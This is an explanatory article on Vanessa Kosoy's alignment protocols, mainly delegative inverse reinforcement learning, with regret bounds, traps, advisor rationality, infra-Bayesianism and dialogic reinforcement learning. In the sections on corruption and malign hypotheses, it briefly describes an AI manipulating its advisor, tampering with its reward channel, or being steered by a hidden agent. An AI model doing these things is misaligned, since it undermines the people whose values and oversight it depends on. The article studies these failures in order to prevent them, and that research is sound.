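# Delegation and value learning in Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocols: from delegative inverse reinforcement learning to superimitation

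## Irreversible mistakes, regret bounds and the advisor

Vanessa Kosoy works on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial agents to pursue what people want. Since 2017 she has proposed a series of protocols, which are rules for how an AI and a person interact while the AI learns the person's values. Each comes with a mathematical guarantee that she has proved or hopes to prove. In the earliest protocol, the AI may hand a decision to a human, the advisor, and watch what the human does. Kosoy calls this delegation. In later protocols, the AI asks questions, or works out from its model of the world who created it and what that person wants. All of these protocols have to deal with the mistakes a learner makes, some of which are permanent.

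### The agent and its regret

The protocols borrow their language from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act step by step in an environment they do not fully know. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent gets an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in the light of everything it has seen so far. Rewards that come sooner count for more. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how much more, and the utility of an endless run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

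U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns 1 at every step scores 1. The time scale t = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the score. With γ = 0.99, it is 100.

Regret is the usual measure of an agent's performance. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected utility of the best policy for the environment minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy. Only an agent that knew the environment from the start could be sure of following the best policy, so regret measures how much utility an agent loses by not knowing it. A regret bound is a proven limit on regret that holds in every environment the agent considers possible. Theorists want this limit to fall towards zero as the time horizon t grows, because an agent with a long future should be able to spend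 a small part of it learning about its environment and still achieve nearly as much utility as the best policy.

An agent faces a panel with two buttons, A and B. In world X, each press of A gives a reward of 1 and each press of B gives 0. In world Y, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in, so it presses A and switches to B if the reward was 0. At worst, it loses one step's reward. Its regret is then 1 − γ, or 1/t, which is 0.01 at a time scale of 100 and 0.0001 at 10,000.

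### When the first press is final

Now suppose the first press settles everything. The right button gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, the wrong one gives 0 forever, and the agent receives 0 until it presses. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy presses A first and q the probability that it presses B first, where p + q is at most 1 (less than 1 if it might never press at all). Its regret is at least 1 − p in world X and at least 1 − q in world Y. These bounds add up to at least 1, so the agent's regret is at least one half in one of the worlds. This holds at every time scale, because the agent can't tell the worlds apart until it presses a button, and by then it can't change the outcome.

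The dead state behind the wrong button is a trap, a state from which the learner can never recover most of the attainable value. If a list of hypotheses contains both X and Y, no learning algorithm can do well under all of them, however fast its computer.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem. Some authors assume that the environment has no traps. Others study episodic learning, in which either the environment resets after every episode or the agent is judged only on its behavior in the current episode, taking damage from earlier ones as given. Agents with such guarantees are reckless. Many keep trying random actions to learn, and Kosoy points out that algorithms with good regret bounds over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be tolerable in a game, but not for a program that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless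 a simulation reproduces every detail that matters.

The opposite response is to refuse to act. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.6 per step instead of 0, and the agent thinks X and Y are equally likely. Pressing a button then has an expected utility of about 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility waits forever. It gets 0.6 per step when it could have had 1, and it never learns which button was good. Kosoy calls an extreme form of this Bayesian paranoia. If an agent's prior (its starting probabilities for the various hypotheses) gives real weight to the idea that lifting its left arm leads to hell, the agent will never lift the arm and so will never learn that lifting it was harmless.

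### Asking someone who knows

If nothing in the environment separates X from Y in time, the information has to come from elsewhere. For any task that people already perform, somebody has this information, though often nobody could write it down as a formal specification. Delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the advisor chooses the next action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the choice and the result.

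In the two-button panel example, each hypothesis now describes both a world and how the advisor behaves in it. If the advisor presses only A in world X and only B in world Y, the agent learns which world it is in by delegating once.

Kosoy requires only that the advisor be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some small number ε. Such an advisor can be bad at the task. Where all the actions are harmless, someone choosing at random among them qualifies. An agent that always delegated to such a person would do badly forever, so it has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then find out for itself which of those are good. Kosoy's algorithm draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while,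 and delegates whenever some hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the action the algorithm is about to take.

The theorem covers an agent with finitely many states and actions and a finite list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a Markov decision process (an environment whose next state depends only on the present state and action) with an advisor who is ε-sane in it. Kosoy proves that for long enough time scales t, there is a policy whose regret stays below a constant times t^(−1/4), whichever hypothesis is true. With high probability, this policy delegates only on the order of t^(1/4) times in its whole infinite run. If the time scale becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls tenfold and the number of delegations grows tenfold, so the share of steps that need the advisor approaches zero. Ignoring logarithms, the constants grow as N^(3/2),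 so a list a hundred times longer makes the bound a thousand times weaker. The constants also grow as ε gets smaller. The algorithm is not "anytime", which means that the designer has to fix the time scale in advance.

This matters for alignment because an AI that learns from a person can damage the source it learns from, by manipulating the person or by tampering with the channel that carries the reward. Kosoy calls this corruption, and an action that leads to it is a trap like any other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley with which Kosoy was then associated, noted in *New paper* (2019) that under certain assumptions the same method keeps the agent's reward and advice channels intact and protects it from harmful changes to its own code. Kosoy left those results out of her paper for lack of space.

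In the theorem's setting, the agent's knowledge of traps comes entirely from the advisor, who is assumed never to enter one. That assumption is plausible for a person doing familiar work, but much less plausible for a person overseeing a machine whose plans go beyond anything people have tried. MIRI mentions a variant with weaker assumptions about the advisor, in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor alone could not.

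### Alignment as a theorem

The protocols belong to a wider programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She first described it in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers model an AI and its surroundings and prove, within the model, that the AI is aligned.

A regret bound can serve as such a proof. If the reward in the formula for U represents what the user values, then low regret means that the AI does nearly as well by the user's values as anything could. But nobody can give the AI a formula for those values, so a useful theorem has to include some way for the AI to learn them. The protocols provide this. Their accompanying algorithms mostly show that a guarantee is achievable, and Kosoy is willing to replace them when better ones are found.

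According to Kosoy, a proof of this kind is useful because it turns a vague worry into a list of assumptions that people can check one at a time. It does not guarantee that a real machine is safe. She compares it to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password. She also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result will carry over to a larger system or a different design.

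Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world and treats simpler ones as more likely, and examines its flaws as a model of a real agent. One flaw is that AIXI has no regret bound, because the computable worlds include pairs like X and Y. Traps also make planning hard. Even with a short list of deterministic hypotheses, finding a policy close to the best one on average is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

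By this standard the 2019 theorem is a useful example, because its assumptions are explicit. It seems that more mathematics could relax the assumption of finite lists, and the advisor's sanity is at least a debatable claim about people. The assumption that the true world is one of the N hypotheses is harder to defend.

### A world too big for the prior

Learning theorists call that assumption realizability. A Bayesian learner's predictions converge on the truth about what it will see when the assumption holds, but may not when it fails. For example, a learner might believe that a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, this learner puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the estimate settles near one half, which is wrong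 but still usable. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a worse case, in which the flips come in blocks that double in length, with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at 6/9, or two thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. The learner keeps making similar mistakes at the end of every block because its prior contains no hypothesis about doubling blocks.

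An AI in the real world is always in something like this position. It has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the AI itself. The world contains the AI and much else, so none of them can fully describe the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained this in terms of prediction, saying that nobody can reliably tell an agent what it is about to do, because the agent might listen and then do the opposite. The user is a further difficulty, because people act on their expectations of the machines they use, so a complete model of the user would have to include the user's model of the AI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the regress with two agents. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, she never finishes.

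One reader of Gelb's post doubted that this matters as much as it seems, since a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general for large networks. But a learner can tell which function it is with a single query, because on a fully linked network of n points the first returns n and the second returns 1. Kosoy granted the example but called such cases contrived. For her conclusion to fail, someone would have to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Her reply seems right, because the example has the first two properties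 but is far from having the third.

### Planning for the worst member of a set

Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their answer, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things out, because it may be a whole set of probability distributions, without specifying which is correct. Economists call uncertainty that can't be given probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits. An agent can hypothesize that every second bit is zero and leave the rest entirely open, even if no computer could predict them. The agent has a prior over many such partial hypotheses, and the truth no longer has to be one of them as long as it lies inside one of the sets.

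To make decisions, the agent values each option by the worst case in the set. In the notation of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the expected value of a payoff f under a set of distributions Ψ is

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

and the agent picks the action that makes this minimum as large as possible. (The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its members is also a member.) Their example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements well enough, but for the people around it, who react to the robot in ways that are hard to foresee, it has only a set.

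*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and includes a small numerical example. The agent chooses between two levers. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks the actual probabilities afresh at every step. The agent pulls the second lever because its worst-case probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first, so it can count on an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must choose a prior over the two ranges. A uniform prior also leads it to the second lever, but a prior concentrated on 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second leads it to the first, whose true probability may be 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent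 stays with the second lever even if the first has long given higher rewards, since a hostile mechanism could be raising those rewards to lure it into switching.

Aryal and colleagues also measured the downside of that stubbornness. In another experiment, one lever gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in "risky" worlds the better lever also carried some chance of losing 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent, against 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the right prior. Worst-case planning therefore protects against a bad prior, but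 it can add regret when the agent already has a good one.

The theory of regret also applies to infra-Bayesian agents, except that regret compares the agent's reward with the most that any policy could guarantee under the true partial hypothesis, rather than with the reward of the best policy for the exact world. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) proved bounds of this kind for repeated choices among levers, treating the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the distribution. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of problems, including episodic reinforcement learning, though their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

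None of this gets rid of traps. A set may have a single member, so worlds X and Y can enter an infra-Bayesian prior as they are, and the two-button argument still holds. The agenda treats traps and the failure of realizability as separate problems, and a protocol for the real world has to deal with both.

### The protocols in order of date

The earliest protocol predates infra-Bayesianism by three years, and its theorem relies on the usual realizability assumption. PreDCA and its successors are based on infra-Bayesianism.

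- 2017: delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI sees no reward and learns what to pursue from the advisor's choices.
- 2019: the paper on delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI does see a reward and uses the advisor to avoid traps.
- From 2019: dialogic reinforcement learning, in which the AI and the user question each other, and then proposals that the AI should do no worse than the user would, and should ask when its hypotheses disagree.
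- 2022: PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, in which the AI infers who brought it into being. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension whose hypotheses describe the physical world from no particular agent's point of view.
- 2023: physicalist superimitation, Kosoy's new name for PreDCA, with computational superimitation as a later successor.

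## Delegative inverse reinforcement learning

The oldest protocol in the series, delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), gives the agent no reward signal. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what reward someone is pursuing from their actions. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that knows neither how its environment works nor what the reward is, and an advisor who knows both. The agent sees the advisor's actions only when it delegates, and those actions are its only evidence about the reward.

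Rewards still accumulate into the utility U, but the agent can't see them. A hypothesis therefore has three parts: an environment, a reward function and a rule for how the advisor behaves. The environment can be almost anything, because the chance of each observation may depend on the entire history. Kosoy does assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses in the prior is true, including its rule for the advisor.

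Here, the agent learns from delegation which actions are safe, as in the 2019 paper, and also what the reward is.

### A special case of a cooperative game

Kosoy presents DIRL as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed CIRL as a formal definition of the alignment problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). CIRL is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward at each step. Before play starts, the human learns a parameter θ that fixes the reward, while the robot has only a prior over θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach the robot.

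Doing the task well is often not the best way for the human to teach the robot. In one of their examples, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth 1.00. If the robot started out treating every θ as equally likely and interprets this choice as an expert's best effort, it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, losing 0.02 on their own items, the robot could have inferred that the two items matter about equally and made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

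The advisor in DIRL doesn't have to teach in this way. Kosoy fixes in advance how the advisor's choices relate to the reward and asks what an agent can achieve with such an advisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a human who acts like a noisy expert as a variation on one who ignores the robot, so by their standard the DIRL advisor is probably a poor teacher. The DIRL agent also has to learn how the world responds to its actions, which both players in CIRL know from the start, and it has to do so in a world that may contain traps.

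### How rational the advisor has to be

The agent can learn from the advisor only if the advisor's choices have some dependable relation to the reward. Let V be the most utility that anyone could still expect from the present point on, and let Q(a) be the most they could expect after first taking action a. The loss of the action is L(a) = V − Q(a), which is zero for a best action. In the basic case, with no corruption, Kosoy calls the advisor β-rational if at every point

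P(a) ≤ e^(−β·L(a)) · P(a*)

where P(a) is the probability that the advisor takes a, and a* is the action the advisor is most likely to take. With β = 5, an action with a loss of 0.1 can be at most 61 percent as likely as the favourite. With β = 50, it can be at most 0.7 percent as likely.

A soft maximizer, a standard model of someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes, satisfies this condition with equality. The condition also implies that the advisor's most likely action is optimal, because if that action had a positive loss, the inequality would require its probability to be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

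In reply to a reader, Kosoy illustrated the condition with three actions. Action 0 is a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. Action 1 wastes a turn, giving a reward of 0 once and changing nothing else. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 for that turn. The loss is 1 for action 0, about 1/t for action 1, where t is the time scale, and 0 for action 2. If t is 1,000,000, an advisor with β = 100,000 takes action 1 up to 90 percent as often as action 2. At that limit, it takes action 1 about 47.5 percent of the time and action 2 about 52.5 percent, and left alone would earn little more than half the attainable utility. But the chance that it takes action 0 is at most e^(−100,000), which has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point.

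### The theorem

Kosoy's theorem applies to any finite or countably infinite set of hypotheses. In each hypothesis, the advisor must be β-rational for the environment and reward, and β must grow faster than t^(2/3) as the time scale t grows. Under these conditions, the set is learnable, meaning that there is a family of policies, one for each time scale, whose regret goes to zero as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true.

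This growth requirement is mild when the only possible mistake is to get a low reward on a turn. Suppose that a person is always three times as likely to pick the action with a reward of 1 for the next turn as the action with a reward of 0. The loss from picking the worse action shrinks like 1/t, so keeping the ratio at three requires β to be about 1.1 times t, which is more than the theorem needs. The requirement is demanding for traps, because their loss doesn't shrink.

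Kosoy first proves the result for a finite list by constructing a policy, then extends it to infinite lists. The extension includes more of the list as the time scale grows: the first ten hypotheses up to some t, the first eleven up to a larger t, and so on. Every hypothesis is eventually included, but the argument gives no single rate at which regret falls for the whole list.

An ordinary Bayesian agent, which gives each hypothesis some positive probability and maximizes expected utility, also works in place of the constructed policy. Kosoy proves that this agent learns any countable list of hypotheses that some family of policies learns, because it does at least as well on average. If its average shortfall from the best possible utility is 0.00001, its shortfall under a hypothesis with prior probability 1/1,000 can be at most 0.01. This bound weakens as the prior probability gets smaller.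 Kosoy believed that the result would give some protection against malign hypotheses, which predict well but contain an agent steering the AI towards its own ends. She left the speed of learning in that case for later work.

### When the agent delegates

For a finite list of N hypotheses, the constructed policy works as follows.

1. The agent starts with equal probabilities and updates them on everything it sees, including the environment's responses and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
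2. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below. At t = 1,000,000 that is 1 percent.
3. It computes the expected loss of every action under its current beliefs. If some action's expected loss is below β^(−1)·t^(−1/3), it takes the action with the smallest one. Otherwise it delegates.

Dropping hypotheses keeps the agent from taking remote possibilities into account forever, and it ensures that every remaining hypothesis has enough weight for the agent to learn something about it. The agent will sometimes drop the true hypothesis, with probability at most (N − 1)·t^(−1/3). For six hypotheses, this bound is 5 percent at a time scale of a million and 0.5 percent at a billion.

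The agent delegates only when every action has too high a loss, averaged over its hypotheses. This can happen only if the hypotheses disagree, because under any single hypothesis some action has no loss. So for each action, some hypothesis the agent still considers possible gives that action a high loss, and under that hypothesis the advisor would take it noticeably less often than its favourite action. The advisor's choice has different probabilities under different hypotheses, so seeing it reduces the agent's uncertainty.

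Kosoy measures uncertainty by entropy, which is ln N when N hypotheses are equally likely and zero when only one is left. She shows that each delegation lowers the expected entropy by at least a constant times β² times the square of the threshold in step 3. The β cancels, leaving a constant times t^(−2/3). Since the entropy starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, the agent can delegate at most on the order of t^(2/3) times.

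### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the regret from acting alone against the regret from delegating. Suppose the agent's threshold for acting alone is t^(−y)/β, for some y to be chosen. The agent acts alone on most of the roughly t steps that matter, and each adds at most the threshold to its regret, for a total of about t^(1−y)/β. By the entropy argument, it delegates about t^(2y) times. Each delegation adds regret on the order of 1/β, because the advisor takes an action of loss L with probability at most e^(−βL), and L·e^(−βL) never exceeds 1/(eβ). Delegation therefore adds about t^(2y)/β in total.

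A lower threshold reduces the regret from the agent's own actions but makes the agent delegate more often. The best compromise is the y at which the two totals grow equally fast, so 1 − y = 2y and y = 1/3. Both totals are then about t^(2/3)/β. Regret can vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is the condition in the theorem.

Ignoring constants, the agent delegates about t^(2/3) times. At t = 1,000,000 that is 10,000 delegations, or 1 percent of its horizon, and at t = 1 billion the share falls to 0.1 percent. But the constants in the proof are large. For three actions and six hypotheses, the proven upper bound at t = 1,000,000 is about 3.2 million delegations, more than the number of steps that matter. The bound drops below t only once t passes about 34 million. The theorem is asymptotic, and it guarantees little at time scales where the agent would probably do well anyway.

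In the three-action example, suppose the agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the roles. It delegates, and once the advisor has taken two different actions, the agent can be practically certain that the third is the trap. It must still tell the useful action from the one that wastes a turn. With β = 100,000, the advisor would take the useful action about 5,250 times in 10,000 delegations and waste a turn about 4,750 times. That lead of 500 is five times the typical random fluctuation of 100. With β = 10,000, which is exactly t^(2/3), the expected lead would be only 50, and noise could easily hide it.

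An agent following Kosoy's policy would stop asking much sooner. With β = 100,000 its threshold is one ten-millionth, and a wasted turn means a loss of one millionth, so the agent acts alone once it is 90 percent sure which action is useful. That takes about 350 delegations on average. If it has picked the wrong action, it wastes every remaining turn, because it never sees a reward that could correct it. A 10 percent chance of this is consistent with the theorem, because t^(2/3)/β is 0.1 here. At t = 1,000,000,000 and β = 100,000,000, the agent would wait until it was 99 percent sure.

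### An advisor with beliefs instead of knowledge

The theorem so far assumes that the advisor behaves like someone who knows the true environment, though no human advisor knows it. But Kosoy can't simply drop the assumption, because no agent could handle both worlds X and Y from the two-button panel if its advisor couldn't tell them apart. She argues that the designer's knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee, and that a designer can reasonably ask the AI to do as well as that knowledge allows.

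Her first corollary formalizes this by giving the advisor a probability distribution over environments. The advisor is β-rational for the environment as those beliefs describe it. The agent's prior covers both the advisor's possible mental states and the possible environments, and under this prior the advisor is calibrated. For example, conditional on the advisor giving world X a 90 percent chance, the prior probability of X must also be 90 percent. Kosoy proves that, under these conditions, the agent's expected utility approaches the highest value that any policy could achieve, when both are computed with the advisor's beliefs and reward function.

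Suppose the advisor at the panel believes there is a 90 percent chance that the world is X. Under those beliefs, pressing A has an expected utility of about 0.9 and pressing B about 0.1, so the advisor presses A, and the agent's best option is also to have A pressed. If the world is actually Y, the reward is 0 forever, but the guarantee still holds because it concerns only what the advisor had reason to expect.

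In another corollary, the advisor's uncertainty does not stop the agent from approaching the best possible utility in the true environment. This holds if the environments that the advisor considers possible form a learnable list, with no pairs like X and Y, and the advisor gave the true environment nonzero probability.

This is the origin of the subjective regret bound, a guarantee that the AI does nearly as well as possible by the user's own values and beliefs. Kosoy argues that, from the advisor's point of view, building an agent with this guarantee is the best available strategy. It also lets the designer pass knowledge to the AI without writing all of it into a prior by hand. Over a finite time scale, the agent might still do worse than the advisor would have done alone, which Kosoy later addressed with a separate requirement.

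### Advisors who stop being reliable

In DIRL, corruption includes manipulation, tampering and the replacement of the advisor by someone else. Kosoy models corruption as a set of histories that the agent can never leave once it has entered. She requires corruption to be avoidable, meaning that some policy earns nearly the best possible utility while avoiding corruption, with probability approaching 1, for a time that grows faster than t. Until corruption happens, the advisor must act as if the agent would do the greatest possible damage afterwards; after that, the advisor may do anything. An uncorrupted advisor therefore avoids corruption, and the agent learns to do the same. Kosoy called this aversion much too strong, because an agent that had already learned enough could notice the corruption and carry on without the advisor.

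Her follow-up *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, from November 2017, allows for degrees of corruption. It measures the advisor's reluctance to take an action by how rarely the advisor takes it compared with its favourite action. Along any course of action, the total reluctance must be at least as large as the total loss, up to an error that vanishes in the limit. An advisor in a partly corrupt state may therefore understate every loss by a small amount δ, provided that the uncorrupted advisor was reluctant enough to take the steps that led there. Over a time scale t, the understatements add up to about δt. For example, if δ is one ten-millionth and t is a million, the extra reluctance over those steps must total 0.1. The theorem still holds with the same condition on β.

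A reader argued that the original definition of an avoidable event lets in trivial cases. Suppose the event is getting hit in the face with a brick before the third step, and the agent could dodge but its policies settle on standing still at the second step. These policies are still nearly optimal, because the hit loses almost no utility over a long horizon. On the reader's interpretation, the definition only requires the policies to avoid the event for one step, which they do, so the event counts as avoidable although it is certain to happen. The example fails because Kosoy's definition requires the policy to avoid the event for longer than t. The reader's broader point, that only lasting losses matter here, does apply to the theorem. The theorem guarantees utility, so it doesn't rule out that the agent will corrupt the advisor at a moment when doing so does little harm by the advisor's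 own values.

### A fallible advisor and a long horizon

Another reader, whom Kosoy addressed as Tom, asked how a soft maximizer could keep an agent out of traps. Such an advisor takes every action with positive probability, including fatal ones. An agent that relies on the advisor therefore has a positive probability of entering a trap, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy replied that this is true of a single fixed policy. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of entering a trap early on, it loses on average about 1 percent of the attainable reward, however long it runs. In DIRL, the agent and the advisor both have a different policy for each time scale t. The chance of entering a trap, p(t), shrinks as t grows, so the expected number of lost steps, p(t)·t, grows more slowly than t.

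Tom also asked why the agent wouldn't always delegate, if a trap is infinitely bad and asking does only finite harm. Kosoy answered that nothing in the model is infinitely bad, because utility always lies between 0 and 1. An agent can accept a small enough chance of a trap, and constant delegation would leave it with the advisor's mediocre score, about one half in the three-action example. A designer can also penalize the agent for each delegation, and the proof still holds.

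These answers settle the mathematical question, but they demand a lot of the advisor, who has to become more careful as the AI's horizon gets longer. People don't become exponentially more reliable because the machine they advise plans further ahead, even though it makes some sense to ask for more care when a trap would destroy more of the future. Suppose a person makes an irreversible mistake once in a million decisions. Over 10,000 delegations, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent. At a time scale of a billion, t^(2/3) is a million, and over that many delegations the chance is about 63 percent.

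The definition of β-rationality may be stricter about traps than necessary. To bound the loss from delegation, the proof uses only the fact that the advisor loses on the order of 1/β per delegation on average. With β = 100,000, an advisor who fell into a trap once in 100,000 delegations would be about good enough for that step, but the definition requires a probability with 43,000 zeros after the decimal point. A weaker condition might therefore be enough, though the advisor's error rate would still have to fall as t grew.

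### Safety in the limit and safety throughout

Michael Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019) argues that even a perfect value learner cannot be guaranteed safe for its whole lifetime. Cohen had recently shown that, under certain assumptions, a particular agent becomes "benign" in the limit with probability 1, and wanted a stronger result that covered the agent's whole lifetime. According to the post, if an agent can learn almost any set of human values from observation, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to record such a sequence.

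Cohen did not consider this a practical danger, but it raised the question of what designers should try to prove if they cannot get certainty over a lifetime. One commenter objected to the post's title and suggested aiming for a familiar kind of bound from learning theory, in which by time T the agent is within ε of the best possible performance with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ shrinks as T grows.

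Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning already offers more than safety in the limit, and pointed to its regret bounds. Cohen then asked whether the AI takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the human do so, which would seem to be the source of all the safety. Kosoy answered that the agent only needs to be confident enough that the advisor could take the action, and that it can infer this from what the advisor did in other situations. The bound therefore grows with the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

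Kosoy's reply answers the question about what to prove. An agent that is safe only in the limit may do something terrible on its first day, so long as it behaves well later. A regret bound includes the losses from that first day, and entering a trap then would lose a fixed share of all the utility there is. DIRL's theorem is also about a limit, but the limit is over agents with longer and longer horizons, and every mistake each agent makes counts toward its regret. The theorem doesn't cover the cosmic rays themselves, because DIRL assumes that the agent's own computations run without error. An agent whose memory has changed at random is no longer following the policy that the theorem describes.

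### An advisor who is merely sane

Kosoy thought the assumption about the advisor was unrealistically strong. Three months after DIRL, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), she removed the requirement that the advisor's favourite action be optimal. Instead, the advisor only has to be ε-sane, the condition that the 2019 regret bound also relies on.

The exact definition expands the best attainable value in powers of 1 − γ, the reciprocal of the time scale:

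V = V₀ + V₁·(1 − γ) + …

Only the term V₀ remains when the horizon is very long, and a sane advisor never takes an action that lowers it. The next term, V₁, reflects losses worth a limited number of turns. The advisor may take actions that lower V₁, as long as it takes some action that lowers neither term with probability above ε. In the three-action example, a sane advisor never takes action 0, but may waste 99 percent of turns on action 1 and take action 2 on only 1 percent.

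A DIRL agent would fail with an advisor like that, because it would conclude that the advisor values wasting turns. The new protocol therefore lets the agent see the reward, so that it can discover that action 2 yields more. The new protocol also requires the environment to be a finite Markov decision process, while DIRL allows almost any environment. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker too. Kosoy's bound on the total reward lost over n steps grows like n^(3/4) with a sane advisor, compared with n^(2/3) in DIRL. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 32,000 with a sane advisor and 10,000 in DIRL.

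Cohen commented on this post too, suggesting that its result covers only ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. That would make the result nearly worthless, because such environments have no traps. Nobody replied to the comment, which seems to misread a line in a proof where Kosoy discards all states that the agent can't reach from its starting point. This doesn't exclude traps, because an agent can reach a trap from its starting point, and the proof doesn't require that it can come back.

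The restriction to finite Markov decision processes is harder to remove. In November 2017 Kosoy gave a counterexample with three buttons, a, b and c. The first press of c, at step τ, ends a counting phase, and rewards arrive only between steps τ and 2τ. Their rate equals the share of earlier presses that went to a in one world and to b in the other. A single wrong press loses only about one turn's reward, so a sane advisor may toss a coin between a and b every time. The agent then sees the same behaviour in both worlds until someone presses c, and after that it's too late to change the count. A rational advisor of the kind DIRL assumes would press the correct button slightly more often, and the agent could detect that over a long counting phase.

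Sanity is still too strong a condition for the case Kosoy cared about most, in which people build an AI to prevent catastrophes that they can't prevent themselves. Her variant for that case, posted the same month, kept the visible reward, so someone still has to supply a signal that tracks what the user values. DIRL had been designed to solve that problem.

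## Dialogic reinforcement learning: learning values by asking questions

In 2019 Kosoy described another way to learn what a user values without a visible reward. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI asks.

People can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose that Dana has a bad knee but doesn't take her painkillers. She may hate feeling drowsy, or she may wrongly believe that the pills are addictive. An AI that only watches her can't tell which, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The difference matters because in the second case she would take the pills if she knew the facts. The AI could find out which explanation is right by asking her how likely she thinks addiction is. Watching her also reveals little about choices she has never had to make. DIRL avoids these problems only by demanding a great deal of the advisor, whose every choice has to reflect its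 long-run loss.

The goal is still a subjective regret bound, and the beliefs used to define it include the user's uncertain beliefs about their own values. The AI doesn't know these beliefs at the start, and the dialogue is meant to convey them.

### Formal questions and their annotations

The AI asks its questions in a formal language, F, which describes a mathematical model of the world from the AI's point of view. The model covers how the environment responds to the AI's actions, what the user values, and which events would manipulate the user or damage the channel between the user and the AI. It also includes the dialogue, so the AI can ask how likely the user is to answer differently tomorrow. Kosoy leaves the form of the values open. They might be a reward that depends on the AI's observations, a reward that changes over time, or one with Knightian uncertainty.

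A question in F asks for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. Questions about anything important would be too complex for the user to read unaided. The AI therefore attaches an annotation in ordinary language, which must explain the question and convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, then answers the question if the annotation is right and they have an answer.

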